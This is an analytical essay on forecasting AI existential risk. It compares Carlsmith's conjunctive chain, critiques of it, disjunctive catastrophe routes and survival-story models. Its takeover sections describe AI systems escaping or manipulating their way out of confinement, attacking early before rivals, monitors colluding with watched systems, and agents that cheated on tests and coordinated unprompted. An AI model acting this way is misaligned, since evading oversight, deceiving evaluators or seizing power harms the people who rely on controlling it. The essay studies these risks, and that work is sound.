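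Failing to update can distort the estimate as much. Suppose a chain has six steps whose probabilities depend only on whether the world is careless or careful about AI, and the two are equally likely. Each step has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 30% chance in a careful one. Before any step happens, each looks 60% likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 4.7%. But each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. Their product is 27%, nearly six times the estimate made without updating.

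Yudkowsky thinks people tend to update too little even when they know they should, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds less than watching him win them. Carlsmith listed a similar worry in his report.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related point about a newer model that treats safety as several layers of protection. It argues that someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should give catastrophe a higher probability than they might first think, because of how the layers depend on each other.

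Multiplication is still a valid method, and the charge of fallacy can be too easy to make. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before he built his model. He thinks that writing out the steps makes forecasters consider each one and helps them avoid overoptimistic plans. A participant in a forecasting tournament also recalled that the best forecasters used the method all the time. Two examples of failure, one of them disputed, are weak evidence that the method usually fails.

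### Soares's comments on the report

One of Soares's main criticisms in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* is the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of about 50%, which pushes the estimate for a chain of n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

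Carlsmith had tried to test for this with a shorter, three-step version of his argument: people can build APS systems (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity (20%). The product is again about 5%. If the number of steps had determined the answer, the shorter version should have given a much higher probability. But Carlsmith already knew the first result, and he admitted he was used to thinking in six steps. A better test would give the two versions to different people.

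Soares's own quick answers to the three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall, while his answers to the six steps came to 69%. The eight-point difference suggests that extra steps lower the total somewhat, even for someone trying to avoid that effect. But it is much smaller than the gap between 5% and 77%, which comes from what the two men believe about AI and about people.

One of those beliefs is about how developers will behave under pressure. Soares expected a chaotic final period in which a company would see clear signs of danger, retrain the system until the signs disappeared, and then use it because a competitor was about to do something worse. This would go wrong if alignment took longer than the time between the first dangerous system and the first reckless use of one, even if alignment were not exceptionally difficult. Carlsmith expected years of work with gradually improving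 systems, and he thought a developer who saw an AI system planning to kill everyone would react much more strongly than Soares predicted.

They also disagreed about whether governments would heed warnings. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning shot and predicted that governments would still fail to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. If an AI system killed 50 million people and stopping it meant turning off the whole internet, he could imagine research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters.

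Soares agreed that an event like that might be enough, but he doubted it would happen. He thinks an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage will probably also be able to kill everyone, or will be soon afterwards, so there may be no large warning that people survive. If few AI systems can reach step 4 but not complete step 5, the 40% at step 5 is much too low. But if AI systems improve slowly between being able to do that much damage and being able to kill everyone, people might get several chances to stop them.

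Carlsmith's general defence was that some outcomes do require many things to happen. The chance that a shark eats you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be tiny. He thinks forecasters need to judge how many separate conditions an argument contains, and that his own has at least two or three: people build the systems, making them safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. If one hidden factor makes several steps more likely, he would add it as a separate step. For Trump, that factor might have been his great skill as a campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested very fast progress or general incompetence among those in charge.

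That remedy works when the forecaster can name the factor. The exchange did not settle whether 5% was too low, and Soares also objected that survival is what needs many things to go right. But it narrowed a vague disagreement about doom to specific ones about warnings, competitors and how quickly AI becomes more dangerous. People can check some of these as AI develops.

### Dissolving AI Risk

In 2022 Alex Bates used Carlsmith's model to reach a lower figure in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He entered the essay in an FTX Future Fund contest, which offered prizes for essays that changed the fund's estimates of AI risk. Bates surveyed people who follow the debate about AI risk, asking for their probabilities at each step. He then drew one survey answer for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this many times. He treated the resulting artificial forecasts as possible worlds with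 different levels of risk.

A two-step example shows the reason for doing this. Suppose each step is equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99% (twice) and 10.89%. Three are below 1%, but the average of all four is 3.2% because the highest one raises it. Bates found the same pattern in his results. About a third of his artificial forecasts were below 1%, while 7.6% were above 35%. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

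For his headline figure he used the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, so that a few high values have less influence. He applied it to the odds, p / (1 − p), and converted the result back into a probability of 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts was about 9.7%, roughly six times as high, and critics concentrated on his choice of average.

Their simplest argument uses Bates's own numbers. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, those cases alone add more than 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

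The same problem arises in betting. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The ordinary mean gives a 25% chance of winning and an average profit of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would turn down a bet that makes money on average.

Bates had borrowed his method from research on why we see no alien civilisations, where it makes more sense. Scott Alexander explained it by imagining that God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion civilisations or none besides ours. The average is 5 billion, but neither outcome produces that number, so seeing none is not surprising. But if a coin flip decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the risk before the flip is the average, 18%.

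A geometric mean can be a reasonable way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, so some commenters thought it defensible for this survey data. But in that case the spread shows how much people disagree, and it doesn't follow that we probably live in a low-risk world. Bates also averaged his artificial forecasts instead of the totals implied by the respondents' own answers. When a critic pointed out that many of those totals were well above 1.6%, Bates replied that the respondents were wrong to give single numbers when they were uncertain.

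Bates said he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the spread. He gave the example of buying a house that a terrible electrician might have wired. If so, the chance of a fire is 50% a year; otherwise, it is 1%. Knowing only the average, you might buy expensive insurance, but it would be better to find out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for researching which kind of world we live in, but it does not reduce the risk for someone who doesn't know yet.

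The spread is also hard to use because the survey answers don't show what causes it. If three-quarters of the high-risk worlds are dangerous because alignment is impossible, there may be little anyone can do about them, but if they are dangerous because careless companies can build advanced AI, laws could change which world we end up in.

Even with the ordinary mean, Bates's forecasts would leave out any catastrophe that skipped a step, because they all used Carlsmith's chain. Survey respondents may also have been especially prone to the multiple-stage fallacy, since many had probably spent little time thinking about how each step affects the next. One critic suggested using several models, including some in which any of several failures is enough to cause catastrophe, and weighting their results by how plausible each model seems. The critic warned that a model made only of alternative routes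 would probably give too high a figure.

Bates replied that Carlsmith's model was the only one he had found with enough detail to use. He agreed that the chance of something going badly wrong after people invent advanced AI is substantially higher than 1.6%, and he narrowed his claims to the kind of catastrophe the contest asked about, in which AI escapes human control.

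## What separate routes to catastrophe have been proposed?

Carlsmith's chain describes one route to catastrophe, which requires every step to hold. Critics had similarly objected that earlier arguments for AI risk needed a long series of events to go exactly as described. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) replied that there are several pathways to disaster and each could be enough by itself, so blocking one would not make AI safe.

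Researchers have since proposed routes that don't require a hostile AI, and routes in which nothing dramatic happens for years. Some items on their long lists repeat others under different names.

### Sotala's alternatives

Sotala expanded his argument in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He thought people relied too much on one story, in which a research group builds a generally intelligent AI system, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, he gave two reasons against this. People who prepare for one story may miss the others, and critics can correctly object that such a specific story has many details that might be wrong. For example, proving that an AI system could never escape from a sealed computer would refute this story,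 but the system's owner might still let it out.

The usual story also assumes that the AI system waits until it has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough power for "complete world domination". Sotala added a lower level, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI system with a decisive advantage could stop anyone from taking power back, while one with only a major advantage might do terrible damage and still lose, so people could recover. But Sotala warned that the damage could weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to cooperate, which might let the next out-of-control system do even more harm.

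Competition could push an AI system to attempt a takeover before it is ready. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding today and would have a 60% chance after another year of preparation, but a rival AI system has a 90% chance of acting first and ruining the plan. Waiting gives the system only a 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% chance, so it does better by attacking now, even though it will probably fail. If many AI systems reason like this, people might survive several large attacks, which would contradict Soares's expectation that there may be no large warning that people survive.

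Sotala listed four ways in which AI could become dangerously capable:

- **Individual takeoff**: one AI system improves very quickly. Cheap computing power might already be waiting for an algorithm that can use it, or AI might design ever faster hardware or ever smarter successors.
- **Collective takeoff**: a group of AI systems becomes more powerful together.
- **Crucial capabilities**: an AI system is exceptionally good at something like biological warfare, hacking or manipulation, even if it is unremarkable at everything else.
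- **Gradual shift in power**: people hand over more and more work to AI because it is cheaper or better.

He also listed three ways AI could become free to act. It might escape by finding a technical weakness or manipulating someone. Its owners might release it, perhaps to make money, because they trust it, or because they are close to death and desperate. Or it might stay officially confined while a company follows all its advice, because the advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

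Combining the two lists gives 12 stories, but they are not 12 separate routes, because in all of them AI systems act against what people want. A reliable way of giving AI acceptable goals would therefore block all 12, while perfect confinement would block only the four in which an AI escapes. Sotala's scheme is a series of steps, some of which can happen in several ways. This makes catastrophe harder to rule out than a critic of the usual story might think, but every version still needs some of the same steps.

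### Takeover by misaligned AI

AI Impacts describes takeover in three steps. People create AI systems that have goals and are better than humans at many valuable tasks, including strategy. This lets the systems take control, either by accumulating wealth and influence or by carrying out a plan to destroy humanity. They then use that control to bring about a future people would not have wanted. The process can be fast or slow and can involve one AI system or many.

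Takeover is a loss of control under both the Singapore and the European definitions. It would be irreversible if the AI systems killed everyone, or if they controlled the weapons, computers and factories that people would need to fight back. The systems would also have a reason to stop people from regaining power, since people might switch the systems off or change their goals.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers this route in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026. He finds the AI 2027 story more realistic than stories in which one system's abilities suddenly jump, but experience with recent models has led him to think it less likely. When today's models misbehave, they usually misread their task or pursue it too eagerly, rather than pretending to do it while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. Barak calls this "bounded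 misalignment" and argues that developers can therefore have AI systems monitor each other.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits Barak's description, because the agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tests. But they also coordinated without anyone telling them to, so it would be risky to assume monitors will never collude with the systems they watch. Barak accepts that secret long-term goals might emerge in more capable models.

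### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which no AI system has to rebel. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can function without human work. People can easily overlook how much this need for their work protects them, because it has always been there.

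In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI does most of the work, people stop receiving that income and have less say in what the economy produces. A company that insists on human decisions about investment and suppliers loses business to one that lets faster AI systems decide. Employers and students also stop investing in skills that AI is about to take over, so AI replaces workers sooner.

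Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had reasons to educate their citizens and share power with them. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Automating the police and army would also remove the chance that officers or soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd.

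Harmful ideologies have so far been limited because communities that follow sufficiently destructive ones tend to fail, and the ideologies disappear with them. AI systems that create and spread culture could preserve such ideologies without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these institutions to repair another can backfire. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but gradually lose nearly all say in important decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities.

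Either outcome could be irreversible because strikes, boycotts and mutinies only work if somebody needs the people taking part, and a country that went back to human labour on its own would fall behind its rivals. The Singapore definition counts this loss of human influence as a loss of control, since it includes people passively ceding control. The European wording might not, because it covers whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model. Every model could still obey its instructions while people as a whole lost their influence, so a regulator who tested the models one at a time might find nothing wrong.

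Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, and show society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people will organise and fight over AI according to how they interpret it, possibly well before it can do what they fear.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. The outcome of a political struggle over mass unemployment is hard to predict from economic incentives alone. Resistance might not make the world safer, either. Jedlička argues that the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions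 to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself.

### Seizure of power by a few people

A would-be dictator today needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Barak worries that AI systems would do none of these things if a government told them to go after its opponents.

This route starts when a small group, such as a government's leaders or a company's executives, controls AI that can do the work of officials, police and soldiers, and uses it before anyone can stop them. Barak notes that US legislators and courts have been slower than the executive branch to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to check the executive's power. The group then uses AI surveillance to find opponents before they can organise.

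Extreme inequality might concentrate power more slowly, without a plot. Barak doubts that an underclass could be permanent in a working democracy, because voters who had lost their livelihoods would demand that the government act. His argument depends on their votes still influencing the government.

Dictatorships often end when soldiers change sides, officials stop cooperating or crowds fill the streets. A regime with automated forces would be much less vulnerable to these threats, so its rule could become permanent. That would disempower almost everyone and could be an existential catastrophe, but it would not be a loss of control over AI, because the AI systems would be following instructions. It is less clear whether it would count as *human* disempowerment, since some humans would still be in charge. This ambiguity made the February survey of existential-risk leaders hard to interpret.

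Precautions against one route can make another more likely. If only governments and a few trusted companies can use the best AI, terrorists will find it harder to misuse, but those governments and companies will have a greater advantage over everyone else.

### Misuse and war

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models deliberate misuse as a fairly direct chain in which an AI model has the knowledge to help make a biological weapon, a malicious person uses the model to make and release one, and many people die.

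Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because cheap programming will let them fix flaws and keep systems up to date. He is less sure about biology. Many attackers may already be able to get the materials and equipment, so lack of knowledge could be their main obstacle. He wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and he wants better systems for detecting new viruses and producing vaccines quickly.

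AI could make war more likely or more destructive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* warns of new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, and of automated systems that make miscalculations or undermine nuclear deterrence. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, examines swarms of autonomous weapons and six ways AI in or around nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. Barak adds that a nuclear power might attack early if it feared AI would soon give its rival an effective defence.

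Neither misuse nor war would leave an AI system in power to prevent recovery, so they would be irreversible only if nobody survived or the survivors could never rebuild. That is a much higher threshold than Sotala's ten million deaths. Deliberate misuse is not a loss of control over AI, and war usually isn't either, unless automated systems escalate a conflict that neither government wanted and people can't stop them.

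### Harms that build on each other

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could develop. Under its decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning against humanity. Under its accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

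Her example of accumulation takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed public trust, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't coordinate a response, partly because nobody trusts what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

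A decisive catastrophe spreads quickly from one source to every part of society. An accumulative catastrophe has many sources, each affecting certain parts, and the damage spreads as these parts put pressure on one another. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that might keep growing while people lose their influence over it. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, the economy and the state stop working.

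Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest on irreversibility. To the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover, she replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Jedlička also criticises her scenario for leaving out resistance that might help. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, resistance to surveillance leads governments to increase it.

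The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales proposes a related model in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A polycrisis is a set of harms that interact to do more damage than they would separately. Bales starts from a fairly mild future, in which no single group dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. In his model, AI causes several kinds of harm, these make each other much worse, and the total is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

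Bales expects harms to interact mainly by weakening society's ability to deal with further problems, such as the next cyberattack or pandemic. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, much as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people who can protect themselves have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

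A polycrisis could then lead to catastrophe by concentrating power in a few people, leaving AI systems to make most important decisions, or making a takeover easier. Bales says that a polycrisis provides no "independent argument for takeover", but it makes an existing danger worse. For example, if a takeover attempt had a 5% chance of success against a healthy society and a 30% chance against one in crisis, the crisis would raise the risk on the takeover route without adding another route.

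For the same reason, the harms themselves aren't independent routes. In a polycrisis, learning that disinformation has crippled a government should raise your estimate of the damage from a cyberattack. Most of the harms on these lists aren't routes at all, because none of them could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. If catastrophe needs several harms to happen together and reinforce each other, the model is partly conjunctive, and each harm on a list doesn't count as a separate chance of disaster.

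Some interactions could also reduce the danger. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to stricter laws that prevent other harms. Bales mentions this but sets it aside because he is exploring how things could go badly wrong. Omitting helpful interactions is reasonable for showing that a polycrisis is possible, but an estimate of its probability would have to include them.

### How researchers have weighed the scenarios

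In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, who published the results as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and give the probability that each of these had been responsible:

- a single hostile superintelligence that quickly gains the power to dominate the world
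- several AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about
- a war that AI has made worse
- deliberate misuse outside such a war
- any other scenario.

The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. These are probabilities given that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't measure how likely one is. For someone who puts the overall risk at 5%, a scenario with a 10% share has a probability of 0.5%. Adding another scenario to the list would reduce the others' shares and leave the 5% unchanged.

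Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians. Almost two-thirds gave at least three of the options 10% or less, yet every named scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most respondents (69%) had become less worried about the single superintelligence scenario since entering the field.

The survey defined an AI catastrophe as one that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Its organisers confirmed that this includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI, built in time, could have prevented. They also acknowledged problems with treating the scenarios as mutually exclusive. The results are mainly of historical interest, because respondents answered years before today's AI agents existed.

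Barak's 2026 list has five overlapping categories: catastrophic misuse, misalignment and loss of control, concentration of power in a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, and what he calls a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine. He is optimistic overall, but if the transition to advanced AI goes badly, he guesses it will be a hot mess. His standard for "badly" is broader than existential catastrophe and includes disasters that mainly affect the United States.

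In his example of a hot mess, voters blame AI for job losses, and their opposition slows data centre construction. After a terrorist group uses AI in an attack, the American government restricts new models to AI companies and national security. China begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

Both the 2020 respondents and Barak gave the most weight to the least specific option. They may be right that none of the well-known scenarios will happen as described. But a vague category covers more possibilities than a detailed one, so it can be the most likely option without being a route that anyone can describe or prevent.

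### Which routes are really separate?

One way to test whether two routes are separate is to ask whether one could still happen if the other were impossible. If every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, misaligned AI would not take over. But people could still lose their economic and political importance (gradual disempowerment), a small group could seize power, and someone could start a war or release a pathogen. If companies never let AI replace most workers, gradual disempowerment could not happen, but someone could still engineer a pandemic.

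By this test, takeover, gradual disempowerment, seizure of power by a few people, and mass destruction through misuse or war are separate routes. Most of the other proposals are versions or mixtures of these:

| Proposed scenario | How it relates to the main routes |
|---|---|
| Sotala's escaped, released or trusted AI systems | Versions of takeover |
| The 2020 survey's hostile superintelligence and influence-seeking AI systems | Takeover by one AI system or by several |
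| The survey's AI systems with easily measured goals | Largely gradual disempowerment |
| Bales's world in which AI makes most important decisions | Gradual disempowerment, made more likely by other harms |
| Bales's extreme concentration of power | Overlaps with seizure of power, but needs no plot |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse | Separate only if the collapse itself prevents recovery |
| Barak's shift towards authoritarian countries | Irreversible only if it leads to permanent rule by a few |
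| Barak's "hot mess" | A mixture; his example leads towards war |

Separate routes can still share causes. All of them depend on companies building very capable AI, and a careless government would make most of them more likely.

One route can also turn into another. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about small groups using AI to seize power, argued that anyone who tried this would probably make a takeover by misaligned AI very easy. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the seizure of power and couldn't easily use other people to control those systems. If the AI systems then kept the power for themselves, a forecaster could list that single catastrophe under both routes.

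## Does survival need everything to go right, or does catastrophe need everything to go wrong?

Suppose there are four things people could get right about AI, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If people need all four to survive, the chance of catastrophe is 94%. If any one of the four is enough to save them, it is 6%.

Nate Soares, who criticised Carlsmith's chain for making catastrophe look too unlikely, thinks survival needs many successes at once. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022), he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. Three philosophers have since built a model in which a single success is enough for survival.

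### Soares's requirements for survival

Soares listed what has to go right under three headings:

- **World strategy**: there has to be some way of using early AGI to stop anyone from destroying the world. A leading organisation has to know about it, accept it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
- **Technical alignment**: researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
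- **Conduct of the leading organisations**: the teams have to care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, notice warning signs and avoid leaking their technology.

Soares gave no probabilities for these requirements, but an invented example shows how they could add up to a high risk. If survival depends on five independent requirements, each 70% likely to be met, the chance of survival is 0.7⁵, or 17%. That leaves an 83% chance of ruin, even though each requirement will probably be met. Soares's full list has about 16 items. If they were independent and each had an 86% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be only 9%.

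Soares expected readers to accuse him of committing the multiple-stage fallacy himself, and he agreed that his requirements are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the requirements' separate probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, survival is at least 10% likely, however many requirements he adds.

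The length of the list therefore matters much less than it seems. Soares's figure depends mainly on his low opinion of humanity's competence. His main evidence is the US government's response to Covid-19, which included banning private testing and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. Neither that response nor the nuclear accidents that Carlsmith cited against him is a close precedent for AI.

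### Objections to the list

A list of requirements for survival, such as Soares's, makes ruin disjunctive by construction, because missing any one requirement counts as failure. One commenter compared it to listing all the ways a perpetual motion machine might break down. The list could be very long, but we can be sure nobody will build one because the laws of physics rule it out. Nothing similar rules out survival, and something missing from Soares's list might save people. For example, AI progress could stall for decades, regulation could stop dangerous projects, or alignment could turn out to be easy.

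Another commenter gave these three possibilities less than 5%, 10% and 10%. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is at least 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%. The risk would then be very high, but putting it above 90% would take a further argument.

Some requirements for survival may also be easy to meet. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that one of Soares's items has basically happened already, since people who see themselves as working on alignment are involved in developing advanced AI. Ten independent requirements at 99% each still give about a 90% chance of survival, so a long list of requirements doesn't by itself show that survival is unlikely.

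Soares would also have to show, for each requirement, that ruin is likely if it alone isn't met and everything else goes well. A critic applied this test to one of Soares's earlier claims, that humanity is probably doomed if it has less than 20 years to prepare for AGI. He asked why 20 years wouldn't be enough if alignment is fairly easy and a competent research community works on it. The person he was debating answered that people might have only two. This answer is stronger now that Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but someone would still have to show that two years would be too few if everything else went well.

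Another commenter, titotal, noticed that Soares assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity but doesn't list this as a step or give it a probability. In the five-requirement example, if failing one or more requirements led to ruin only half the time, the risk would fall from 83% to about 42%.

Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is easy to beat. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, overtook some 2,500 years of human thinking about the game after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit, but weaker evidence about takeover, because an AI system can't practise taking over the world millions of times.

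### When one success can make up for a failure

Soares acknowledged that some of his requirements trade off against each other. For instance, a very good technical solution might make coordination between companies less important. Alex Lintz, who had discussed the model with Soares, included these tradeoffs in his own version, *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022). In it, avoiding catastrophe requires a "sufficient combination" of success in alignment research, cautious deployment decisions, and coordination between those who could deploy AI.

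Trade-offs can change the answer more than any plausible adjustment to the individual probabilities. These are the results for the same five independent requirements at 70% each:

| What people need in order to survive | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| All five successes | 17% |
| At least four | 53% |
| At least three | 84% |

If people can repair or do without just one failure, their chance of survival triples.

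A company with no working method of alignment can't make a superintelligence safe by being careful. But it could decide not to build one, and if governments stopped everyone else from building one, nobody would need an alignment method yet. *The Problem*, a later statement from Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes roughly this position. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but says a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this. Political success could then make up for failure in technical research, at least while the restrictions last.

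### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If people survive, at least one premise must be false. The philosophers describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories:

| Story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
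|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | AI keeps improving, and may speed up its own improvement |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI powerful enough | Every developer gains by continuing, and one that stops can't stop its rivals |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | AI systems and people will compete for resources and control |
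| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity | Safety methods are fallible, and small risks accumulate |

A technical plateau would have to come early to ensure humanity's survival. Cappelen and colleagues argue that millions of AI systems with only human-level intelligence could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and many of its weapons. A shortage of training data or the need for a new kind of AI design might slow progress for decades, but that would be too short a delay, because their question covers the next few thousand years.

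They think accidents are among the more plausible routes to a ban. Besides nuclear accidents, they cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and no government has banned either. A larger accident would be more likely to lead to a ban but is less likely to happen, and a large enough one would kill everyone before a ban could be passed. None of the precedents has lasted close to a thousand years.

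Alignment could succeed even if AI systems don't share human values, as long as they are indifferent to people. Their goals might involve only obscure mathematics, for example, or leaving for space. But AI companies can't sell systems that leave for space, so they would go on to build more useful ones, which might be less indifferent. Even an indifferent system might resist people's attempts to control it.

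Oversight is difficult mainly because it has to keep working for so long. If safeguards had only a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one such failure in a thousand years would be 63%. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to help improve the safeguards, but they also expect periods when the safeguards lag behind new abilities. Because their argument relies on risk accumulating over time, it gives much less reason to expect oversight to fail by 2050 than to expect it to fail eventually.

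### Turning the stories into a probability

Because one survival story is enough, catastrophe happens only if all four fail. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the next one, and four tails mean destruction. The probability is

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails)
× P(cultural plateau fails, given no technical plateau)
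× P(alignment fails, given no plateau of either kind)
× P(oversight fails, given that everything else has failed).

As in Carlsmith's chain, each probability is conditional on the earlier failures, so the stories don't have to be independent. For example, the probability for oversight is the chance that it succeeds when AI systems are already extremely powerful and misaligned. Someone who estimates how well oversight would work on today's systems will probably be too optimistic.

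Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Fan of alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
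| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

If destruction requires four failures, its probability is about 6% when each failure has a 50% chance and 66% when each has a 90% chance. The pessimist's probability that each survival story fails is nine times the strong optimist's, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times as high.

The philosophers conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They reject the strong optimist's numbers because every story faces serious difficulties, and use a simpler calculation instead. If the two kinds of plateau together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the overall risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together must then have at least a 75% chance of saving humanity.

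They overstate how demanding this standard is for optimists. A 50% chance that alignment succeeds and a 50% chance that oversight succeeds if alignment fails already give a 75% chance of survival. Many people who think the risk is low would accept both figures. Their calculation is better evidence that the risk is hard to dismiss entirely than that it is above 5%.

The estimate also covers a different event from most forecasts. "Destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can't make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems rule but leave people fairly free in their personal lives, which many forecasters would call permanent disempowerment. The 5% risk covers several thousand years, and almost any share of it could fall in this century.

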